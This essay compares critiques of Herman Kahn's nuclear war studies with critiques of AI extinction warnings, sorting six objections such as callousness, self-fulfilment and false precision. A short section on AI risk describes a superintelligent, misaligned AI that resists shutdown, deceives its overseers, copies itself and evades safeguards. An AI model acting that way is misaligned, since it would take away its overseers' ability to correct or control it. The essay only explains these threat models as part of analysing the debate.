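# Objections to Detailed Catastrophe Scenarios, from Herman Kahn's Nuclear War Studies to AI Extinction Warnings

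## Catastrophe scenarios and six objections to them

In 1960 Herman Kahn, a physicist and military strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, published *On Thermonuclear War*, a technical study of how a nuclear war might go and how many people it might kill. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Both men wrote about mass death as a technical problem and were attacked for it. A 1965 review in The New York Review of Books recalled a critic who had asked in outrage whether Kahn really existed. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, called the rhetoric of Anthropic's staff "deranged".

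Kahn wrote detailed scenarios and, according to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (2014), had no use for probabilities in them, while Hubinger gave a probability without a scenario. An objection to one may not apply to the other, so it helps to distinguish the objections before judging them.

### Scenarios, forecasts, plans and fiction

RAND's analysts took the word "scenario" from film and theatre, where it meant a short plot sketch. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, repeat a story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the word and that Kahn liked it because it emphasized storytelling more than forecasting. Kahn's own loose definition, which the historian Peter Galison quotes from a 1962 book, covers any attempt to describe a "hypothetical sequence of events" in any amount of detail. A catastrophe scenario is a step-by-step account of how a disaster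 could happen, written to inform judgment rather than as a firm prediction.

Later writers defined the term more precisely. Spaniol and Rowland collected 77 definitions from the literature on scenario planning and counted the words in them. The typical definition describes a scenario as a plausible story about the future that deals with forces outside its users' control and belongs to a set of stories that differ in some important way.

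A scenario differs from a forecast mostly in claiming less confidence. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* reserves "prediction" and "forecast" for the statements that claim the most confidence, and uses "projection" for those that claim less and "scenario" for those that claim even less. Analysts usually write between two and seven scenarios at a time, and the spread among them shows how unsure everyone is. A scenario must still be likely enough to deserve the attention of busy people, but nobody has settled how likely that is, and much of the dispute over AI extinction is about this threshold.

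A scenario is easier to distinguish from a plan, which sets out what someone intends to do rather than what they may have to respond to. It is harder to distinguish from fiction, and Spaniol and Rowland grant that scenarios are necessarily fiction. Unlike a novelist, though, a scenario writer can't rely on coincidence, because a scenario is useful for planning only if readers can follow the causes from one step to the next and find them believable.

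A scenario can be useful even if the events in it never happen. The Climate Change Science Program's report mentions a 1960s exercise about a Soviet invasion of Iran, in which one participant realised that the local supply of usable jet fuel was ten times larger than anyone had thought. Iranian households cooked and heated with kerosene, which jets can burn. The report also warns that a reader can mistake an illustrative scenario for a confident prediction, which it calls a fundamental error, and that an author can build a scenario to justify a decision already made.

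### The minimum on nuclear war

The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki got their energy from splitting heavy atoms. Wang's *The Logic of Nuclear Exchange and the Refinement of American Deterrence Strategy* puts their yields at about 12,500 and 22,000 tons of TNT. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, also fuses heavy forms of hydrogen, and its yield can run to megatons, or millions of tons. One megaton is 80 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In a passage reprinted in Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), Kahn wrote that people ask how much of a country is gone after an attack with the smaller bombs, but whether the country will continue at all after an attack with multi-megaton bombs. Strategists of the period counted the dead in megadeaths, or millions of deaths.

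Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to respond with unacceptable harm. Kahn distinguished between deterring a direct attack on the United States, deterring other extreme provocations, and deterring lesser ones with graduated, tit-for-tat responses. The first strike, an attack that aims to destroy the other side's weapons before they can be launched, is a problem for all three. Kahn held that whoever strikes first has an advantage in most situations short of automatic mutual annihilation. If a surprise attack could wipe out either side's forces, each side has a reason to strike first and knows that the other does too. A minor crisis or an accident could then start a war that neither government wanted. Kahn called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

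Civil defence covers the shelters, evacuation and stockpiles meant to keep civilians alive in a war. Shuttleworth's *Closed System*, in the *New Left Review*, summarised Kahn's central thesis as the claim that with enough civil defence a nuclear war need not end in total devastation. Shuttleworth replied that this is perfectly acceptable and only a matter of degree, since a nuclear war on Earth would have a very low casualty rate if everyone were evacuated to the moon. Civil defence also affects deterrence. A government that expects most of its citizens to survive can threaten war more believably, and its opponent may suspect that it is building shelters to prepare for one.

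### The minimum on AI risk

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. The two together are more frightening than either alone. If a weak system pursues the wrong goal, its makers notice and switch it off. A system much more capable than its makers could foresee this and would have a reason to prevent it, because being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal. The behaviours that Axios lists as worrying researchers follow from this: deceiving overseers, copying itself, evading safeguards and resisting shutdown.

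Speed makes the problem worse. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI automatically improving its own capabilities. This process could move faster than people can understand or contain it. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says most people could then die.

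Even without misalignment, people could also cause a disaster by using powerful AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. A person's p(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, covers all of these scenarios, so two researchers with the same p(doom) may fear quite different things.

Kahn's readers could doubt his casualty figures, but they knew the bomb existed. The dangerous AI described in extinction warnings is still partly hypothetical, so critics can dispute whether anyone will build it.

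### Six objections

The callousness charge is that calm, detailed discussion of mass death is immoral in itself or dulls moral feeling. Kahn (1962), in *In Defense of Thinking*, reported the claim that such thinking makes planners indifferent. The New York Review's critic had a milder suspicion, that Kahn was probably only trying to be unemotional and his loose vocabulary made him seem callous. Tone is weak evidence for or against the charge. It would be justified if people who wrote or read such accounts then gave less weight to lives in their decisions.

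The self-fulfilment objection is that describing or preparing for a catastrophe makes it more likely. The New York Review warned in 1965 that the more ordinary nuclear war seems, the more likely it is to occur. To support this objection, a critic would have to show that publishing a scenario affects what particular people believe and do, and that their actions make the risk higher than if nothing had been published.

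The false-precision objection is that numbers and dates can suggest knowledge nobody has. Kahn conceded part of it. In an extract that Wohlstetter reprints, he wrote that figures might give "an appearance of great certainty", but he saw no other way to communicate even an intuition accurately, and he used words like "about" and "might" throughout the text as a corrective. With AI, insiders and outsiders can also understand the same figure differently. Axios reported that inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear something closer to an engineer's failure rate for an aircraft. The objection is good when an audience would decide differently if it saw the honest range of estimates instead of a single figure.

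The implausibility charge holds that a scenario is too far-fetched to guide action. Newport, for example, doubts that agents built on large language models can become superintelligent on their own. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* argues more generally that people have expected air war, radioactive fallout, overpopulation and the exhaustion of resources to end civilisation, and civilisation is still here. The essay concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and deserves its own evaluation, which weakens this argument. The track record is even less help for human extinction, since no one would be around to record a correct forecast. A good implausibility objection identifies the step in the scenario that fails, or shows that the steps together are too unlikely to merit attention. Newport's objection does identify a step, but it must account for the leaps in autonomy and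 in AI's ability to speed up AI research that Axios described over the preceding year.

Another objection is self-interest: a warning can bring money, power or standing to those who give it. Many people read Hubinger's post as fear marketing by a company about to sell shares to the public. The post had endorsed a warning from Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested and had nothing to gain from the company's valuation. That helps his own case but does little for colleagues who stayed. The objection is stronger the more a warning rests on the speaker's word rather than on reasons other people can check.

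The last objection is that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms. Newport comes close to it in arguing that AI can do a great deal of damage without superintelligence, because agents with hacking tools and few safety checks are already dangerous. The objection needs evidence that present harms get less coverage, money or legislation as extinction gets more.

### Whether it is true and whether to publish it

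Kahn noticed that much of the criticism of *On Thermonuclear War* was about whether anyone should have written the book, rather than whether he was right. He listed three versions of this objection: nobody should think about these problems in detail; only the military or the government should, in secret; or, if outsiders must, they should keep the results from the public. A critic could hold any of these views and still agree with every figure in the book.

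The implausibility and false-precision objections concern whether a scenario is true, or at least how much confidence the evidence supports. The callousness, self-fulfilment and distraction objections concern the effects of thinking about scenarios and publishing them. The self-interest objection is harder to place, because it gives a reason to check a scenario, though critics usually offer it as a reason to disbelieve one. Kahn liked the physicist Leo Szilard's remark that politicians ask why someone said a thing, while scientists ask whether it is true.

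Whether a scenario is true or false does not settle whether it should be published. Kahn himself accepted that some technical details of weapons had to stay secret, however accurate they were, and the kerosene in Iran is an example on the side of falsity. Finding a scenario disgusting is not the same as finding a mistake in it. An author who has shown that a disaster is possible still has not shown that the public is better off with a detailed account.

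### Merton and the prophecy that causes its own fulfilment

Of the six objections, the self-fulfilment charge is the only one that concerns how publishing a claim may change whether it is true. Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, gave the standard account in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), using a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A false rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and depositors rush to withdraw their savings. No bank can pay everyone at once, so by the next day it has failed and the rumour has become true. Merton contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit.

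Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation", and the behaviour it provokes then makes it true. People often leave out the requirement that the belief be false at first. In one of Merton's examples, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation helps to bring on the war.

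Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, offers a test for self-fulfilment. In the example, X attacks Y because X believes that Y is aggressive, and this causes Y to attack X. The prophecy fulfilled itself if Y would have stayed at peace had X thought Y peaceful. If Y would have attacked anyway, X was simply right. Biggs adds that at least some participants must mistake their belief for a mere reflection of the facts. Because the two cases look the same to those involved, the charge of self-fulfilment is easy to make and hard to prove.

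Kahn's defence, as The New York Review of Books reported it, was in effect that the test does not hold for his work, because nations were going to escalate anyway and might as well know the risks. The reviewer thought this "not such a bad" answer, but it omits that Merton's mechanism depends on people believing war is coming. A scenario describes only a possible war, so readers would have to mistake it for a prediction. The reviewer worried about a different mechanism, in which leaders come to think a limited nuclear war is survivable and take bigger risks, which they could do without expecting war.

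The opposite case is a warning that prevents what it predicts because people hear it and change their behaviour. Merton, in a footnote, called this the "suicidal prophecy". Most people who write catastrophe scenarios hope for this outcome, but it makes their predictions look wrong. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book, warned that industrial pollution would poison the world. Palladium counts that among the apocalypses that never came, but also notes that most wealthy countries made industry filter and treat its waste during the 1970s. Whether the book was a failed forecast or a successful warning depends on what moved those countries to act, which is Biggs's test again. Authors also cannot take credit for every predicted disaster that fails to happen. According to Palladium, the fear that "cobalt bombs" would make the whole Earth radioactive was mistaken because weather spreads fallout too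 unevenly to cover the globe.

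## What Herman Kahn calculated about nuclear war

Kahn joined RAND in 1948. In 1957 he and about twenty colleagues set out to estimate how many Americans could survive a nuclear war and what the country would be like afterwards. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) describes their work on shelters, long-term fallout and economic recovery. They hoped that protecting civilians would give the United States a reasonable chance of surviving as a nation and leave its government freer to act abroad in peacetime.

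The study was small, with team members spending an average of four months on it, and RAND paid for it with its own money. In 1959 Kahn took leave to join Princeton University's Center of International Studies, where he turned the work into long lectures. That June he gave Congress a short version, which appears in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959). The lectures became *On Thermonuclear War*, which sold 30,000 copies, according to Wohlstetter.

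Kahn argued against the belief, which he thought most experts shared, that any thermonuclear war would end in mutual annihilation. In 1955, 52 Nobel laureates had declared that nations unwilling to renounce force would "cease to exist". In the first chapter of *On Thermonuclear War*, he complained that this statement did not distinguish between attackers, defenders and neutrals or mention degrees of damage. He called *On the Beach*, Nevil Shute's novel in which fallout kills everyone, "interesting but badly researched". But he granted that most of the laureates could defend their view before a technical audience, and that people who believed in recovery would often have trouble documenting theirs.

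### Tragic but distinguishable

The best-known page of the book has a table headed "Tragic but distinguishable postwar states". It pairs numbers of dead with the years the economy would need to recover. *Herman Kahn in fact and fiction* (2011), a blog post by an admirer, points out that the recovery times vary by a factor of 100, depending on the damage to cities. The Hoover Institution sums up the book's lesson as "disasters come in very different sizes".

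According to Wohlstetter, Kahn thought that in the early 1950s the public could hardly tell a war with 2 million deaths from one with 100 million, but that by the end of the decade it could. The distinction matters because someone who regards both wars as "annihilation" has no reason to prefer a policy that would reduce the deaths from 100 million to 2 million.

Suppose a war would kill 100 million people without preparations and 20 million with them. Either would be the worst disaster in American history, but 80 million more people would survive the second. A critic can accept this and still reject Kahn's conclusion. The preparations might not work, or they might make war more likely, which is the main worry about fallout shelters. The survivors' lives might also be so bad that saving them achieves little.

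In *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities*, Kahn (1958) proposed a federal programme costing around $500 million. In the version he gave to Congress, $100 million would buy radiation meters, $150 million would go towards finding and stocking existing buildings that could protect people from fallout, and much of the rest would fund research and planning. He estimated that some inexpensive measures might save between 20 and 50 million lives.

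He also estimated that a larger effort, combining moderate civil defence with reasonable military programmes, should protect about half the population against an all-out surprise attack in the 1960s with high confidence, another quarter with medium confidence and the last quarter with low confidence. He did not give probabilities for these confidence levels. He said the estimates would get worse as the Soviet threat grew, and that by the early 1970s even minimum measures might cost tens of billions of dollars and be less reliable.

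### Whether the survivors would envy the dead

Kahn thought it plausible that cheap preparations could make the country "an acceptable place to live" within a year of a war. In his prepared statement to Congress, he predicted that the economy could return to about half its prewar level in the first year and recover fully in 5 to 15 years.

Kahn got these figures by dividing the United States into an A country, made up of the 50 to 100 largest cities, and a B country, made up of everything else. The B country had well over 100 million people and a lot of wealth. Kahn calculated that even if an attack destroyed all of the A country, the B country could probably survive and rebuild it in about ten years.

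The calculation assumes that a society can survive the loss of a vital part, unlike a human body, which dies if it loses one vital organ. Kahn noted that before the First World War many experts had compared international trade to such an organ, and wrongly expected any war to be short because nations cut off from trade would die. He also pointed to the Soviet Union, which lost about a tenth of its people and, by its own account, a third of its wealth in the Second World War, and had recovered by 1951. This is evidence that a modern state can recover from enormous losses, but the Soviet losses came over several years and left no fallout on farmland.

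Kahn told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, "We have no faith in that calculation." He said that nobody knew how to make it and that he couldn't tell whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

He then conceded something even more important. His team had looked at each effect of an attack separately. They believed that with cheap preparations the country could handle the fallout from an attack of the size the committee was studying, if the attack did no other damage. They believed that it could rebuild its largest cities if it had evacuated them first and lost nothing else. And if a war killed a third of the population but did no other damage, the survivors "would bury their dead, go into a period of mourning", and carry on. Kahn said that "we never even looked at" the very important question of what would happen if all these things occurred at once.

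Kahn believed, "not strongly" but "moderately strongly", that the interactions would probably not be crucial for an attack of this size, but he was certain that they would be very important for a larger one. This is a big gap in his analysis, because a real war would cause all of these effects at once. Survivors who could rebuild a city in ten years with healthy workers and clean food might take far longer, or fail, if they were sick, hungry and grieving.

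### Strontium in the milk

Food is the clearest example of how much Kahn's forecast depended on people's behaviour rather than on physics. Fallout contains strontium-90, a long-lived radioactive isotope that the body stores in bone much as it stores calcium. It falls on grass, cows eat the grass, and people drink the milk. Scientists measured contamination in strontium units, each equal to a trillionth of a curie of strontium-90 per gram of calcium.

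A simple calculation suggested that ten megatons' worth of fission products, spread evenly over the country's farmland, would contaminate food beyond the peacetime limit. Kahn multiplied the ten megatons by ten to allow for decay and weathering, and by ten again because fallout lands unevenly. He still called the calculation misleading, mainly because it applied peacetime standards to a country that had just been through a nuclear war. He suggested sorting food into four grades instead.

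| Grade | Strontium-90 | Who would eat it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Low enough to keep children at or below 50 to 100 strontium units | Children and pregnant women |
| B | About 10 times as much as A | Anyone willing to pay a high price |
| C | About 100 times as much as A | Anyone, cheaply |
| D | About 1,000 times as much as A | People over 40 or 50 |

Kahn estimated that the strontium allowed by grade C would give the bones a dose of about 20 roentgens a year and probably shorten life by less than a year. He reserved grade D for older people because they absorb little strontium and would die of other causes in the 20 or 30 years that bone cancer takes to develop.

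An official at the Atomic Energy Commission asked Kahn how much more B food would cost than C food. Kahn guessed 5 or 10 cents a quart. The official thought the difference would have to be at least $50. Kahn conceded to the committee that if people refused to eat moderately contaminated food, the country would not recover very quickly. It would either go hungry or put the effort it needed for rebuilding into getting clean food.

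He proposed that the government set the standards in peacetime, after proper debate, and print handbooks in advance. People would then have less reason to suspect that officials had invented the limits after the attack out of necessity. The proposal is sensible and shows that he saw the problem, but we can't tell from it what frightened parents would do.

Kahn treated genetic damage similarly, accepting that it might last for a thousand years but arguing that it would raise the normal rate of congenital defects in any one generation only fractionally. Carbon-14, another product of nuclear explosions, would still be causing genetic damage after 10,000 years. Kahn found that damage acceptable when spread over such a long period, but said he would find it much less acceptable if it all came within 20 years.

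Kahn was right to count by generation if the question is whether a society can keep functioning, since each generation has to care for its own sick. But spreading the damage over generations does not reduce the total number of victims. Most of them would be born long after the war, and a table of the dead and the years of economic recovery leaves them out.

### What later estimates did to the argument

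By 1962 the favourable cases already looked worse. According to Burr (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained to President Kennedy why he had rejected an Air Force proposal for a force able to carry out a first strike. Estimates for a war in 1968 showed that the Soviet Union would still have 100 intercontinental missiles after the American strike. If it fired them at cities, it could kill roughly 50 million Americans outright, "even with fallout protection".

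In the late 1970s the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated the deaths from a large Soviet attack on military, economic and population targets. According to a document at the National Security Archive, the estimate was 60 to 88 million, or 47 to 51 million if the cities were evacuated in time. Kahn could have claimed some support from this, because evacuation would save millions of lives, though about 50 million people would still die.

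The same office doubted that counting survivors and factories was enough to predict recovery. Its report, *The Effects of Nuclear War*, granted that a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy under favourable circumstances, but recovery would also depend on whether the survivors could organise themselves. Since rural people were more likely to survive than city people, the survivors would not be a cross-section of prewar America. This is a direct problem for Kahn's B country, which was supposed to rebuild the cities without the people who had lived and worked in them.

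Nuclear winter was a more basic challenge. In the 1980s atmospheric scientists argued that smoke from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight, cool the continents and ruin harvests far from any target. Researchers still disagree about how much smoke would rise that high and how severe the cooling would be.

The fire danger from nuclear weapons was public knowledge in 1959. Frank Shelton, a physicist at the Defense Atomic Support Agency, told the same committee that a 10-megaton explosion could ignite kindling 25 miles away. He also described the firestorm at Hiroshima, which burned for about six hours under a large cloud of smoke. Kahn mentioned large fires among the ecological effects he thought more relevant to a war 5 or 10 years later.

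Kahn expected farming to adjust fairly soon after a war, with the United States growing crops and raising meat and Argentina supplying dairy products. In a severe nuclear winter, Argentina's harvests might fail too, and sorting food by its strontium content would not help if there were very little food. Kahn's recovery times therefore depend on a climate in which the survivors he counted can grow food.

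Kahn limited his claims. He told the committee that no physical law guarantees that a country can get through a nuclear war, that only data and calculations could show it, and that "even bridges occasionally fall down". He also said nobody knew whether a country could survive a war fought 30 years later. He did not claim that his figures showed nuclear war to be survivable in general.

### The Doomsday Machine

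Kahn also described a Doomsday Machine, which in Wohlstetter's summary would automatically destroy the world if an adversary committed certain provocations. Kahn used it to test ideas about deterrence. He wrote that a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable.

The machine meets many of these criteria. Nothing could be more frightening. It is inexorable because no one has to decide to retaliate, and this makes the threat persuasive, since the enemy cannot hope that a president will lose his nerve. It might be cheap compared with fleets of bombers and missiles, and engineers could perhaps make accidents very rare. But nobody can control it once it has started, so it kills everyone if deterrence fails even once, whether through a mistake or because an enemy does not believe the threat.

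Kahn argued that a deterrent must not look too dangerous to the country that owns it, to its allies or to neutrals. He wrote that perhaps two-thirds of the world's people did not feel that the Cold War was their quarrel "but feel it is their world". He thought that even the enemy should not feel more insecure than necessary, because it might strike to end its anxiety. Kahn also reported that most people he asked preferred a system that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack over one that no attack could destroy but that carried a one percent risk of accidental war.

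The machine is a caricature, but it resembles a policy that many sensible people supported. A government that relies on mutual annihilation to deter every kind of aggression makes much the same threat, except that a person has to carry it out. In a 1960 magazine article, Kahn called it "ill-advised" to use such a threat to deter anything less than an attack on one's own country, because neither enemies nor allies would believe it. Kahn rejected the machine, but Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* later made it famous, and many people now remember him for it.

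### Why he used numbers

Kahn defended his figures as more than a way to communicate intuitions. People were suspicious of calculations, he wrote, "and correctly so", but analyses without numbers were no less misleading. The laureates' phrase "cease to exist" illustrates his point, because nobody can check it against a particular attack or use it to compare two policies. A prediction that the economy will return to half its former size within a year may be badly wrong, but a critic can ask what factories, workers and food it assumes.

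Kahn acknowledged that the sums in his $500 million programme were "quantitative expressions of intuitive judgments". He admitted that he could not fully document them as an analyst, but said he was prepared to defend them as a citizen and taxpayer.

Kahn's hedging words helped less than he hoped. From "about 20 million", a reader learns that the true figure is probably somewhere near 20 million, but not that the calculation leaves out the combined effects of hunger, disease and radiation, which were the largest uncertainty in his work. Elsewhere he did warn that the results of large attacks "are not really mathematically predictable" and that nobody could accurately calculate even the upper and lower limits. But these warnings are in the text, and a critic or a journalist can reprint a table without them.

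The word "megadeath" has a similar problem. It reduces 20 million and 100 million deaths to 20 and 100, which makes them easy to compare and easy to read about without thinking of anyone in particular. Kahn could shock people without it. He used ordinary English, ending with "It is just that simple," when he told Congress how Americans would carry on after losing a third of the population.

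## The outcry against On Thermonuclear War and Kahn's reply

James R. Newman, a mathematician and an editor of *Scientific American*, asked in outrage whether Kahn really existed. Reviewing *On Thermonuclear War* in the magazine in 1961, he protested that no one could write or think like this. He called the book "a moral tract on mass murder" and said it explained how to plan the killing, carry it out, escape the consequences and justify it afterwards. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005) calls the review notorious. Kahn weighed about 300 pounds, and the article reports that he answered the question about his existence by gaining another ten.

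Other readers of the 668-page book came to the opposite view. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963) set Newman's phrase "bloodthirsty irrationality" beside the physicist Ralph Lapp's description of Kahn as a "disarmamentor". The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, had warned in February 1961 that anyone who managed to finish the book would probably be furious, and that the direction of their anger would depend almost entirely on their existing views.

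Kahn wrote to make nuclear war less likely and less deadly, and the Crimson's reviewer counted at least 15 concrete proposals for arms control in the book. Newman was wrong if he meant that Kahn wanted a nuclear war or didn't mind one. But Kahn's good intentions don't answer a milder version of the complaint, the charge of callousness. He treated killing on this scale as something a government could plan for and come through, and that may make it easier to contemplate.

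### The jokes

Kahn's conclusions caused some of the offence. In the chapter that asks whether the survivors would envy the dead, he answered that with adequate preparations a war need not prevent "normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors". His manner caused more offence, as when he imagined a president asking how he could go to war when almost every American city would be destroyed, and supplied the reply, "That's not entirely fatal, we've built some spares."

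A reviewer in The New York Review of Books recalled another line, in which someone tells a vomiting fellow victim to pull himself together and get back to work because he has received only ten roentgens. The reviewer took it for unintentional sick humour. The speaker is brusque, but the line is part of Kahn's sensible case for radiation meters. People vomit from fear as well as from radiation, and a meter would help tell the two apart.

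Kahn's book grew out of briefings for analysts and officers that could last three days, and he was proud that he could be funny about nuclear war. One of his routines concerned a real problem in deterrence. The Soviet Union must believe that the United States will hit back hard, but also that the retaliation will stop short of all-out attack. Kahn's solution was to put General Curtis LeMay, who really would hit hard, in charge of the bombers, and to give him an assistant whose job was to shoot him when war broke out. Kahn would then fill Europe with missiles and put the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell in charge of them, with an assistant who would shoot Russell in a crisis.

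A listener who laughs at this joke has understood why it is hard to make a threat both frightening and limited. Other jokes didn't help explain the subject. The American Conservative's *Clown Prince of Nuclear War* quotes Kahn wondering, in a discussion of mutations, whether "parents will learn to love two-headed children twice as much". The line explains nothing about genetic damage, so a reader who found it callous hadn't missed an argument.

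Critics also attributed language to Kahn that he had not used. The New York Review described the Kahn of popular imagination as "plotting 'megadeaths' on computers", but the word "megadeath" does not appear in *On Thermonuclear War*. Kahn said in 1982 that the peace movement used the word, but that he knew of no analyst who did.

Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi, whose history *The Worlds of Herman Kahn* covers the book's reception, thinks his most strident critics were guilty of slander. According to the Washington Examiner, she compares their anger to the "decency crusades" against comic books, whose leaders claimed that lurid pictures harmed young minds. The comparison fits in one respect, since Newman and the crusaders both worried about what a text would do to its readers. It is too kind to Kahn in another. Children who read horror comics did not command bombers, and Kahn gave briefings to officers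 of the Strategic Air Command, who did. (He told them that they had "wargasms" instead of war plans, because their only plan was to fire everything at once.)

### Amoral rather than immoral

William Lee Miller, who wrote on religion and politics, made a better case than Newman in a magazine article of April 1961. He thought it absurd and naive to blame writers for the world they discuss. He objected instead that the book was amoral. He granted that a technical treatment of social problems could produce important knowledge, but called it "fatally defective" at the highest moral level. Miller believed that people feel a basic revulsion at weapons of mass destruction, that nobody should try to overcome it, and that a certain awe should surround the subject.

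Kahn answered with a friendly letter that October. He agreed that a technical approach is not enough for moral questions, but he thought moral judgment would rest on ignorance without one. He pointed out that he had not used formal game theory, the mathematics of choices between opponents, which critics kept bringing up. He explained that he had written for professionals, and that stopping to stress the horror would have made his arguments less persuasive to them. He added that readers who already felt the revulsion were "hardly likely to lose their moral feeling" over a book that expressly left the subject out.

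This last claim is a prediction about readers, and Kahn offered no evidence for it. Elsewhere in the letter he came close to undermining it. Miller had remarked that even clergymen, by constantly handling holy things, "become insensitive to holiness". Kahn quoted this as proof that people can't do their work in a state of intense awe. He was probably right about that, but the clergymen have still lost something through their daily work. If strategists are like them, the people who advise governments on nuclear war are the ones whose revulsion at it has faded most.

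The socialist press was less polite and sometimes funnier. Dissent's *And Where Will I Get A Malted?*, printed as a review of Kahn's book, opens with a tale about a man who could sleep anywhere and had already slept through seven big fires. Kahn could have used the same story to illustrate the American public's inattention to the danger of nuclear war.

Another essay in the magazine, *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, accused Kahn of showing that anything can happen in a war, giving no reason to think any of his scenarios likely, and then demanding endless resources to prepare for them. This is a serious objection to using scenarios without probabilities. Preparing for one disaster takes money and attention away from preparing for others, so a planner needs some idea of which are more likely, even if he doesn't assign them probabilities.

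In the New Left Review, Shuttleworth discussed Kahn's second book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), which argued against the assumption that any nuclear war would be a "spasm" in which both sides fire everything at once. Kahn wrote that the two sides might instead destroy a city each, then another, until one of them called a halt, and that if they stopped early, fewer people would die than in the Second World War. Shuttleworth conceded that a war limited to military targets was possible in theory, and that Kahn's view had become orthodox among Western strategists, but he thought Kahn had substantiated few of his conclusions.

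Shuttleworth blamed Kahn's methods. Kahn had cited the example of physicists, who pick out the features of a situation that interest them and calculate with those. A physicist can then run an experiment to find out whether the neglected features mattered, but Kahn could not. When officers told him that he was unqualified to speak about war, he liked to ask how many thermonuclear wars they had fought recently, but he had no experience of one either.

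By 1965 The New York Review's critic had decided that Kahn was not a monster, but the critic still worried about his influence. The critic wrote that Kahn had made nuclear war banal and that people rarely resist what is banal, and asked who would be shocked if the president used small atomic bombs in Vietnam the next day.

That is the charge of callousness made as a prediction, and later events offer a rough test of it. The United States fought in Vietnam for years afterwards, lost, and never used a nuclear weapon. The same review ends with a reporter asking Kahn why the country did not use its enormous power there, to which Kahn replied, "public opinion". Both suggest that the public kept its revulsion. However, most of the public had not read Kahn, and those who had may have felt less of it.

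### Readers who turned against the balance of terror

Kahn also frightened people about deterrence. The Crimson retold one of his scenarios, in which the Soviet Union announces that starting tomorrow it will take over Western Europe at the rate of one country a month. Its note to the president lists two alternatives to giving in. He could retaliate on a limited scale in each country as it falls, but this would devastate the places he wants to save, and they would probably refuse the help. He could also launch an all-out attack on the Soviet Union, but its surviving missiles and bombers would then destroy American cities.

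The scenario depends on the delay. In a sudden attack a president might retaliate out of rage or reflex, and the enemy has to allow for that. A president with a month to think will notice that carrying out his threat means national suicide. Even a reader who believes the Soviet Union would never send such a note can learn from it that the threat of annihilation does not deter every kind of aggression. This partly answers the *Dissent* essay. Kahn used an unlikely case to find a fault in a policy, much as an engineer might test a bridge with more lorries than will ever cross it. But the essay's objection applies again when Kahn asks for money to fix the fault, because the value of the fix depends on how likely the case is.

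Reason's *On Herman Kahn* quotes the editor Norman Podhoretz, who wrote that if he wanted to convince a sceptic that there was no security in the balance of terror, he would send him to Kahn's works far sooner than to the pacifists'. A sceptic discounts a pacifist's argument because he expects pacifists to dislike nuclear weapons, but Kahn accepted the weapons, wanted more money for defence, and still concluded that the prevailing strategy could fail. The article comments that the balance of terror worked in the end. It did, but a single success over four decades doesn't show how close it came to failing.

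Kahn also had admirers in politics. Senator Hubert Humphrey, a liberal Democrat, put an abridged version of *On Thermonuclear War* into the Congressional Record and praised its "intellectual honesty and rigor". The socialist Norman Thomas, who wanted every country to disarm to the level of a police force, thought people who shared his hopes should pay attention to Kahn. Kirkus Reviews expected Kahn's second book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, to change minds on the fringes of the campaign for a "Sane Nuclear Policy".

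Generals who wanted a first strike also liked him. His wide appeal could mean that he was objective, or just as easily that each camp took from a very long book the parts it already agreed with.

### "A warm, human error"

Kahn gave his full answer in the opening chapter of *Thinking About the Unthinkable*. The Hudson Institute, the research organisation he co-founded in 1961, reprints the chapter as "In Defense of Thinking". He began with examples from outside nuclear strategy. In Victorian England, he wrote, brothel keepers held thousands of girls by force or fraud, and the trade lasted as long as it did partly because respectable people could not mention it. He thought many people were still going without treatment for diseases they were too ashamed or frightened to think about.

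Kahn allowed that people may do well not to think about a bad thing when thought cannot make it any better. Everyone is going to die, for example, and he was glad that few people dwell on it. Silence becomes harmful when it brings the danger closer. That seems the right test, and it puts a burden on Kahn as well as on his critics, because he had to show that thinking about nuclear war in this much detail would improve matters.

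Kahn replied that people who thought nobody should analyse nuclear war in detail were behaving like the ancient kings who punished messengers for bad news. The punishments delayed the news without changing it, so the kings made worse decisions.

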